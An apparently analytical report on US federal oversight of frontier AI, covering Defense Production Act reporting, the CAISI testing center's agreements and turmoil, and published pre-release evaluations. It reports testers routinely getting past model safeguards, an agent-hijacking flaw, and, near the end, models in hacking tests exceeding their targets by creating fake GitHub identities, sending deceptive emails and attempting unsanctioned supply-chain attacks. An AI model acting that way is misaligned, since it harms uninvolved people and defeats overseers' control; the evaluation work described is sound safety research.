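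Before the guidance was issued, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. It did so on January 26, 2024, two days before the department's deadline, according to the Federal Register (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to share their safety data "every time they train a new large language model", a broader requirement than the thresholds set.

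The public learned very little about this survey. Six months later, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that Commerce had released almost no details of the requirements. The department said the general threshold was then higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". Officials therefore probably learned more from the survey about planned models and security than about the test results of finished models above the threshold.

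### The proposed quarterly rule

On September 11, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed replacing the single survey with regular reporting. A company would have to notify the Bureau every quarter if it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

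A company that reported a large training run and then had nothing new to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology companies, and that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Even at $200 an hour, this would cost the whole industry $1 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of training one frontier model.

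The draft kept the general threshold but changed the one for clusters. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so a company could not avoid the reporting duty by spreading a cluster over several linked buildings. The Bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

The questions would cover the three subjects in the order and a fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. The Bureau wrote that the order required this fourth category, but section 4.2 lists only the first three. The addition was useful because companies might discover a danger in some way other than red-teaming, but it also gave critics of the Bureau's legal authority another objection.

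A more practical weakness was that the draft tied reporting to calendar quarters instead of release dates. A company could tell the Bureau on April 15 that it would start training in May, then answer the first questions by early summer, before it had a finished model to test. In July it would report that training was continuing. If it finished training in August, ran its tests and released the model in early September, its next notification would not be due until October 15, and the 30 days for answering questions would start only after that. Unless the Bureau had asked sooner, the government could receive the test results two months after the public got the model.

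The draft covered American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone else in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report, even if it later offered the model to Americans. Everything companies submitted would have been confidential, because the law forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. Outside researchers therefore could not have used the reports to check the companies' public claims.

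### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The order used the Defense Production Act to create this duty without a new act of Congress. Congress passed that law during the Korean War so that presidents could direct private industry toward military needs. Its best-known power, in Title I, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers. Lawfare points out that Biden instead used Title VII's much milder power to gather information.

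The relevant provision, section 705, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It also specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey particular industries, including the AI sector in 1994.

The Bureau tied its questions to military supply. It argued that manufacturers were already putting AI models into aircraft, tanks and intelligence equipment, and would want to use more powerful ones. The government therefore needed to know which companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable them or turn them against the United States. On this reasoning, red-team results are information about the quality of a defense supply and about the threats the military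 must prepare for.

Opponents thought this stretched the law too far. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, objected that "there's not a national emergency" on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told a House hearing that the order would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that the duty violated developers' privacy and property rights.

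Rounds's objection is weak, because section 705 does not require an emergency. Bullock and colleagues make this point, and they answer the argument about production by saying they regard safety testing as part of making a sophisticated product. They note that a 2018 Commerce study of the C-17 military aircraft devoted more than ten pages to security spending by the aircraft's suppliers.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues more carefully against the duty. She accepts that the wording of section 705 is broad, but argues that the president may use it only for the purposes of the Act, chiefly to secure goods and services needed for national defense. Past presidents used the Act for things like minerals, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and she thinks the reports were really meant to help the government write future regulations. Courts might also apply the "major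 questions" doctrine, under which they hesitate to read a sweeping new power into an old law unless Congress clearly granted it.

Part of this argument is unconvincing. Mehra quotes the order's opening sections, which mention fraud, bias and lost jobs, to show that the order was about general social harms. But Section 4.2 covers biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the theft of weights, which are much closer to defense. The Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours also makes it hard to call the reporting itself a major economic burden. Her point about purpose still has some merit. Companies had to report whether or not the military had any interest in their models, and many supporters of the duty wanted it more for public safety than for military supply.

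The most doubtful feature of the duty was that it was ongoing. Although Bullock and colleagues reject the critics' main arguments, they call the "ongoing" requirement unusual, because earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time. They also note that President George H. W. Bush, signing amendments to the Act in 1992, complained that peacetime surveys of this kind would intrude on American businesses, though his remark is not binding. But in the declaration of policy in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), the U.S. Congress tells defense agencies to "continuously assess" industry's capability in peacetime as well as in emergencies. An agency could do that by repeating a survey every quarter, which would differ little from requiring quarterly reports.

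The January 2024 survey looks lawful, and the quarterly rule looks defensible but more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially its open-ended fourth category. No court ever ruled on whether either was lawful.

### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Bureau had not yet issued a final rule, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *United States*. The quarterly reporting system therefore never began, and the revocation also ended the order's instruction to collect test results, its thresholds and its assignments to NIST. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements for developers.

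Three days later Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025). It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". If they could not do this immediately, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed. The testing center survived, as did its voluntary agreements with developers, which did not depend on the reporting duty.

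Trump's orders did not change section 705, and Mehra argues that a narrower disclosure order, aimed at specific threats from foreign adversaries, could be lawful. A president who wanted to issue one would still depend on Congress to renew the Act, because most of its powers are temporary. Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* proposed a further five-year extension.

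## The federal testing center and its agreements with developers

The 2023 order required developers to report their own test results, but it did not give federal experts the right to test models themselves. The government has relied on voluntary agreements between its testing center and individual companies for such testing. The first two agreements date from August 2024, when the reporting requirement was still in force, and they continued after it ended.

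### The first agreements

On August 29, 2024, the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a kind of agreement that is not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the center to receive major new models before and after public release. The center and the companies would research together how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The center also planned to work closely with the British AI Safety Institute in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

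The agreements set up a framework for receiving "major" models, a term NIST did not define, but they do not quite promise that developers will hand over every one. A company could presumably release an update it considered minor without offering it for testing. Access after release is useful because developers keep changing their products after launch and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

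The companies had good reasons to sign. Federal experts can check whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerously accurate, for example, which a developer can't easily do because much of what the government knows about the subject is classified. The memoranda were also not binding, so signing carried little legal risk.

### The memorandum of October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which Biden issued on October 24, expanded the center's testing duties. It made the center the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested and divided the work among several agencies. The center would lead unclassified tests for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. Agencies with secret knowledge would run classified tests alongside it.

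| Who | Task | Deadline, from October 24, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks | 120 days |
| Energy Department | Seek the ability to test models for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days |
| Testing center | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release | 180 days |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the center | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 210 days |
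| Testing center | Report to the president on its findings | 270 days, then at least once a year |

The center's deadline for testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation" because the memorandum did not require the companies to cooperate. They did so quickly, and within a month the center and the British institute published their first joint test, of an Anthropic model.

Under the memorandum, if the center or another agency found that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly, the center would send the developer the finding and any recommendations for reducing the risk. The developer did not have to follow them or delay the release. In its reports to the president, the center had to summarize its findings, state whether it had thought fixes necessary and assess how well any fixes had worked. These reports would be the closest thing to an official record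 of which models had caused concern, but the memorandum did not require anyone to publish them.

Biden issued the memorandum to carry out an instruction in the 2023 order, which Trump revoked less than three months later. Trump's administration kept much of the arrangement but based it on its own instructions. NIST now attributes the center's role as industry's main contact to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and the center's agreements reflect his directives and Trump's AI Action Plan.

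### Borrowing experts from other agencies

The center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, to bring these agencies together. The founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
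- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce, which the center chairs. Its members develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

If a model explains how to purify a toxin, a computer scientist at NIST can measure how often it gives the same explanation and how easily a user can get past its refusals. But someone who has worked on chemical defense can judge much better whether the explanation would work and whether it contains a step that amateurs usually get wrong. The taskforce gives the center access to such people without hiring them, which matters a good deal because the center has so little money.

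### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. xAI had never signed the 2023 commitments. Meta and Amazon had signed them, but neither company was included in the 2024 announcement or this one.

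The five agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release. NIST says that they also support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it is unclear whether the agreements require them to.

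By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that companies had not yet released. That total seems to include tests of models already on the market, and NIST did not give a separate figure for pre-release tests.

The purpose of the testing has narrowed since 2024. Under Biden's memorandum, the center's tests could also cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. The May 2026 announcement focuses on national security and the government's understanding of "international AI competition". The government still expects developers to improve their products voluntarily in response to the tests.

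Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first showed an error message and later led to the center's own site. The department gave no explanation, but it does not seem to have canceled the agreements. In July, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three companies among those working with the center.

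### The terms nobody has published

NIST has described the agreements in press releases but has not published their text. The descriptions do not mention any government right to delay a release. A memorandum that is not legally binding could hardly contain an enforceable right of this kind, and events in June 2026 suggest that the newer agreements do not contain one either. When the government wanted Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, it used export controls, which it probably would not have needed if Anthropic had already agreed to wait for permission.

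Neither the center nor the developer has any known duty to publish test results, and it is unclear whether a company can stop the center from publishing. Companies would have reason to ask for a veto, since a report might reveal trade secrets or an unfixed weakness, but they could also use it to suppress embarrassing findings.

There is also no known minimum period for testing. A company that handed over a model on Monday and launched it on Friday would have given access before release, although four days might be enough only for automated tests and a little red-teaming. Biden's memorandum gave the Energy Department 30 days to finish the first nuclear evaluation, but it did not require the developer to wait 30 days before launching.

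Several other unpublished terms affect how much a test is worth:

- which new models a company has to offer
- whether the testers get the weights or only send questions to the company's servers
- whether the company must submit the model again if it changes it before launch
- how a company can end its agreement

The third of these could matter most. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the center may test a version that the public never gets.

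### The center's legal basis

The Commerce Department created the center within NIST after Biden signed the 2023 executive order. No law establishes the center, and it relies on NIST's general authority. In 2020, Congress told NIST to support the development of AI standards and a voluntary framework for managing risks. That is a reasonable basis for testing models that companies offer, but it does not let the center require companies to submit them.

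Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, points out that neither federal officials nor the companies are legally required to listen to the center, so its influence depends on whether people in power find it useful. In June 2026 the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, and the center's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer still concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which the president's senior advisers fought over among themselves.

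The lack of a statute also makes the center easy to change. Two administrations have given it three names and different priorities without asking Congress, and a future commerce secretary could presumably close it. Bills in Congress would write its role into law, making it more stable even if they added no new powers.

### Money and staff

The center's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the center's, but it includes a $10 million loan to the center from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million. By either comparison, the British institute gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

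The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times as many staff, so it can spend nearly twice as much per employee. The extra money could pay for better salaries, more computing time or specialist contractors, all of which matter when testers have only a few days with a model.

These figures exaggerate the difference in one respect, because the American center can draw on experts from the NSA and the national laboratories through the TRAINS Taskforce. But these experts have other jobs, and their agencies can call them back. The center also has a strong reputation for technical skill, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

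Transformer also notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American center found. The center may have told the companies about weaknesses privately or shared its findings only within the government. Still, the absence is odd, because both companies are American and have agreements with the center. Legal authority cannot explain the difference, since the British institute has no regulatory powers either. Transformer thinks the British institute has more influence because other parts of the British government work closely with it.

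### Turnover at the top in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the center, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him later that month and resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, later wrote to Lutnick that Fall had resigned, but also mentioned reports that the White House had ousted Fall.

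NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center while continuing to run NIST. Quartz (2026) reported that he had joined NIST only on June 30 and that the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The department had not named one by early November.

Testing can continue for a few months without a permanent director, because the technical staff do most of it. The vacancy is more likely to do damage when a result is inconvenient. If testers find a serious problem two days before a launch, someone has to call the company's chief executive, and perhaps the White House, and press the point. An acting director with another large job is in a poor position to do that, and Burns's removal may have made his successors more cautious.

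### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the 2026 order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to the summary of the Journal's account in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

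According to the report, the decision came amid security concerns, particularly that powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The report also described a rivalry within the government, in which some officials thought the order, which gave the NSA a leading role, assigned a new group work that the center already did.

The security argument has some force. A report on which model is best at breaking into networks could help attackers choose their tools, and a detailed account of a failed safeguard could help people exploit it before the company fixes it. But the center could leave out such details, or wait for a fix, and still publish its general conclusions. Publication is especially important for the center because it cannot block a release. The threat of a critical public report was one of its few means of putting pressure on a company that ignored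 its advice. Outsiders could also use its reports to check developers' claims about their own models.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports on DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

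The center did not stop publishing entirely. In July the center and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and in October the center issued its recommended practices for handling incidents. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. But outsiders can no longer count on the center to publish its findings about a particular model, whether good or bad.

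Two years after the first agreements, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration on August 3 which agencies and officials evaluate the risks of AI models and decide on their release, and what part the center plays. They also asked what legal authority the government was using, whether independent experts could take part, and how a company could challenge a decision. They requested answers within 30 days.

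Ten days later, Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why the center had lost two directors, why details of its agreements had disappeared and why officials had blocked its reports. He was particularly concerned about Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate", but Khanna cited reports that it had dropped this subject from its latest publications. He gave Lutnick until September 1 to reply.

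### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The article did not name the office, and it is unclear whether "report" means sending occasional updates or taking instructions. CNA had reported in October that officials from the testing agency were to move to the White House, which gives the AP's account some support.

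Critics fear that political staff could tone down or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees a wider move toward treating AI safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret, which he thinks pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Earlier events in 2026 support some of this concern, but they also show that the center was never very independent. The White House had already removed one director, and administration officials had reportedly stopped the public reports, while the center still formally answered to the Commerce Department. The new arrangement would make such interference easier and less visible to outsiders.

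Others see a chance for the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of June partly support this view, since the White House made the important decisions and the center had little part in them. Testers might have more influence if they spoke directly to the president's advisers instead of first sending their findings through NIST and the Commerce Department. The White House also seems to want a way to check companies' claims. Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies", as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. He suggested that private auditors could examine developers while officials could still verify the results and pursue enforcement.

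Government testers would still need a clear job in such a system. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role they have if the largest companies also set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside firms. One answer is that federal testers can use classified knowledge and don't need to win the developer's next contract. That independence from the developer is worth much less if they cannot publish their findings or if their superiors want a particular answer.

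The center's greater influence could outweigh its loss of independence if the White House gave it a permanent director, more money and a written right to publish its conclusions. As of early November, the center had no permanent director, and its regular budget was still $10 million.

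## How the government tested unreleased models, and what it found

Two reports from late 2024 are the best public record of how federal testers examine an unreleased model. The testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute (US AISI), produced both with its British counterpart (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute). One covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and the other covers OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Newer models are far more capable than either, but the center does not seem to have published anything as detailed about an unreleased American model since.

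### From access to feedback

Testers begin by choosing which risks to examine. For Sonnet, the two institutes chose biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. They included AI development partly because a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack might still help someone build a model that can.

Both institutes took many of their test tasks from public collections, which save time and often include human scores. But a model's training data may contain the answers to public tasks, so the British institute also used 32 hacking challenges that its own and outside experts had written privately.

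Many of the tasks require the model to take actions as well as answer questions. In their full report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that the testers' software sends the model the task, a list of its tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of turns. The tools included a command line, the programming language Python and, for hacking tasks, Ghidra, which helps an analyst work out what a program does when the source code isn't available.

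Before the scored tests, the testers try the model on practice tasks and read the logs. If it keeps failing because of a confusing prompt or a faulty tool, they fix the problem and then run the full set. Otherwise, a model could look harmless only because the testers had set it up badly. In the hacking tests, they gave the model ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked, since a real attacker can also keep trying.

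The institutes ran the same tasks on models already on the market, because a score of 35% means little without a comparison. This helps show whether a new model would give the public any dangerous ability it does not already have. The institutes also had results from PhD-level experts for biology, and the fastest human team's time in competition for the public hacking challenges.

The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before release. They published the Sonnet report four weeks after launch and the o1 report 13 days after launch. Neither report gives the number of days the testers had with the model.

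### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In biology, the American testers asked Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as finding the mistake in a procedure or reading a table from a research paper. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on laboratory procedures, scientific figures and planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA. It did about as well as the experts on tables. It slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only after the testers gave it software for analyzing sequences. Earlier evaluations had often tested models without such tools and could have missed this ability.

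These questions covered ordinary research skills, not biological weapons. The British institute ran its own biological tests but chose not to publish the findings.

To test hacking skill, the American testers used 40 challenges from public competitions, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%) and the best of the older models, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 14, a difference too small to matter. None of the models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

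The British institute graded its 47 challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. Sonnet solved 90% of those suited to a technical person with no security training and 36% of those at "apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience). Experts also gave it hints on some challenges it had failed, which showed how much human help it would need in a way the score alone could not. On one apprentice-level task, they supplied the right strategy and the outline of the code, but Sonnet still could not write a working attack.

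For software and AI development, the American testers gave Sonnet nine machine-learning problems, such as training a program to recognize sea creatures in underwater photographs. On a scale from 0% (no improvement on the starting program) to 100% (the best human result), Sonnet averaged 57% and the best older model 48%. That difference was not statistically significant either.

The most worrying results concerned safeguards. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI reported that the American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods, and that the British testers could do so routinely. The institutes added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that developers may have defenses beyond those built into the model.

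The institutes wrote that no one should take the results as showing whether Sonnet was "safe or appropriate for release". They had covered only a few kinds of risk, and they expected users with more time to find better ways to use the model and to get past its safeguards.

On launch day, Anthropic mentioned the joint testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. Neither that document nor the institutes' report mentions any change made to the release because of the findings.

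### OpenAI's o1

The o1 test covered the same subjects except for safeguards. The institutes could not have judged the public product's safeguards fairly in any case, because the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned to add before release.

The American testers had more help this time. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The cyber specialists read records of the models' actions and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were.

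The early version of o1 was bad at using tools and often put its answers in the wrong format. The testers adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and reran the full set of tests. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet 3.5 | Best older model then | o1 | Best reference model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
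| 40 public hacking challenges (U.S.) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (U.S.) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The full report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its overview but 36% in the detailed results. The table uses 36%, which also appears in the institutes' summary.

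Only o1's result on the public hacking challenges stood out. o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. It was reliable on just one of these three, which it solved in all ten attempts, and it solved another in one attempt out of ten (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). On the British challenges, it did no better than Sonnet.

On biology questions about DNA and proteins, o1 came close to the human experts when it had sequence-analysis software. The testers also rewrote some multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce its own answer, and most scores fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 when the correct length was 379. The American institute said it was still uncertain what these results meant for real-world risk.

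Scores from the two reports are hard to compare because the testers changed the limits on time and attempts. Sonnet averaged 57% on the machine-learning problems in November, but no more than 49% in December, when it served as a comparison for o1.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) says that the institutes tested a version of the model but leaves out their results. Nothing suggests that the tests changed the release. A delay would have been hard to justify based on these scores, since o1 was mostly no more capable than models already available to the public.

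### What the successors can do

By 2026 that reassurance no longer held. The British institute now uses 95 narrow hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. The set the institute used for o1 had only two expert-level tasks.

GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. By July 2026, the best models were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten.

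OpenAI reported stronger results for GPT-6 Astra, which it began rolling out in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results come from a version with special access, and the ordinary product is more restricted.

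Mythos is a better guide to Anthropic's most capable models than Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company's newest Sonnet, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a faster, cheaper complement to its larger Opus model.

Getting past Sonnet's defenses in 2024 gave someone a fairly weak hacking assistant, whereas getting past Astra's could give them one that finds unknown flaws in a web browser's code.

### Weaknesses the companies fixed in 2025

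Government testers had more visible influence on the companies in 2025, when they worked with the companies to fix problems. In July, the American center examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and other software for its user. The center used its early access to understand the system, then red-teamed it after its public release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in an OpenAI agent, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged in. CAISI's experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further work they demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI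 fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

The British institute concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. Its testing began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and details of how its monitoring worked. The two teams met about once a week. When the testers reported a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the defense and the testers tried again.

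The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, some by correcting how it enforced its rules, and others by retraining its filters. According to OpenAI, the British institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

The testers had help that a criminal would lack, including inside information and accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban, so some of the weaknesses they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. Testing this way still seems a sensible use of limited time, because a company can fix a weakness even if the tester found it under unrealistic conditions.

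Anthropic also worked with both governments. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the research led both companies to make concrete security improvements. However, most of the detail about OpenAI comes from the company itself, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in presenting a success.

None of these accounts mentions a company delaying or canceling a launch because of the findings. Some fixes came before the summer launches and others after, and users benefited from both. But people were already using ChatGPT Agent when the center found the attack. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before release. That is probably true for fixing flaws, but testing after launch cannot protect the first users.

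### More than 40 evaluations, and the reports on Chinese models

NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but few are public. Apart from the two 2024 reports, the center's published evaluations of particular models mostly concern Chinese systems, which it tested after their release.

These reports show how much the center can tell the public when it wants to. Its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek covered performance, cost, security, censorship and use around the world. NIST announced that the models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". His statement sounds more like trade promotion than measurement, and the reports themselves are more balanced.

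For example, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, with six American and Chinese models on eight tests. Its report names each test and gives every score. Kimi solved 40% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges that the center had also used on Sonnet and o1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But Kimi beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, 93.1% to 91.8%.

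The center also measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. The center counted downloads too, and in the first month the model had a tenth as many as DeepSeek's R1 had over the same period. These findings could help a company choose a model, but some of them have little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

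In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that its overall abilities were about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI looked only at hacking and found a smaller gap. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. The CAISI and UK AISI estimates can both be right, because a model may be further behind in some skills than in others.

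The two institutes tested Moonshot's next major model together. It was available as a product from July 16, 2026, and the company planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported three main findings:

- Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. It never reached the most serious stage of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.
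- It was better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest hacking model with published weights, and completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts.
- Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the testers asked.

The institutes said that they had run only a small selection of tests, that the simulated network had no defenders, and that they had switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full abilities. They published their findings four days before the weights were due to be released, which was close to a useful warning. But neither government had a publicly known agreement with Moonshot, and nothing suggests that the company changed its plans.

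The center has therefore told the public very little about the models it could influence before launch, though it has published a good deal about others. The need to protect unreleased products does not explain why so few reports appear, since the center can publish them once the products are on sale, as it did in 2024.

### The British results on GPT-6 Astra

The British institute kept publishing work on American models in 2026, including its hacking tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its most troubling results were about what models did without being asked.

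In July, two models went beyond their assigned targets during the institute's own hacking tests and acted against real people and organizations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute disclosed the incident on August 4, worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind, and notified the users the models had contacted.

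The institute then tested a pre-release version of Astra for similar behavior in simulations. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. UK AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

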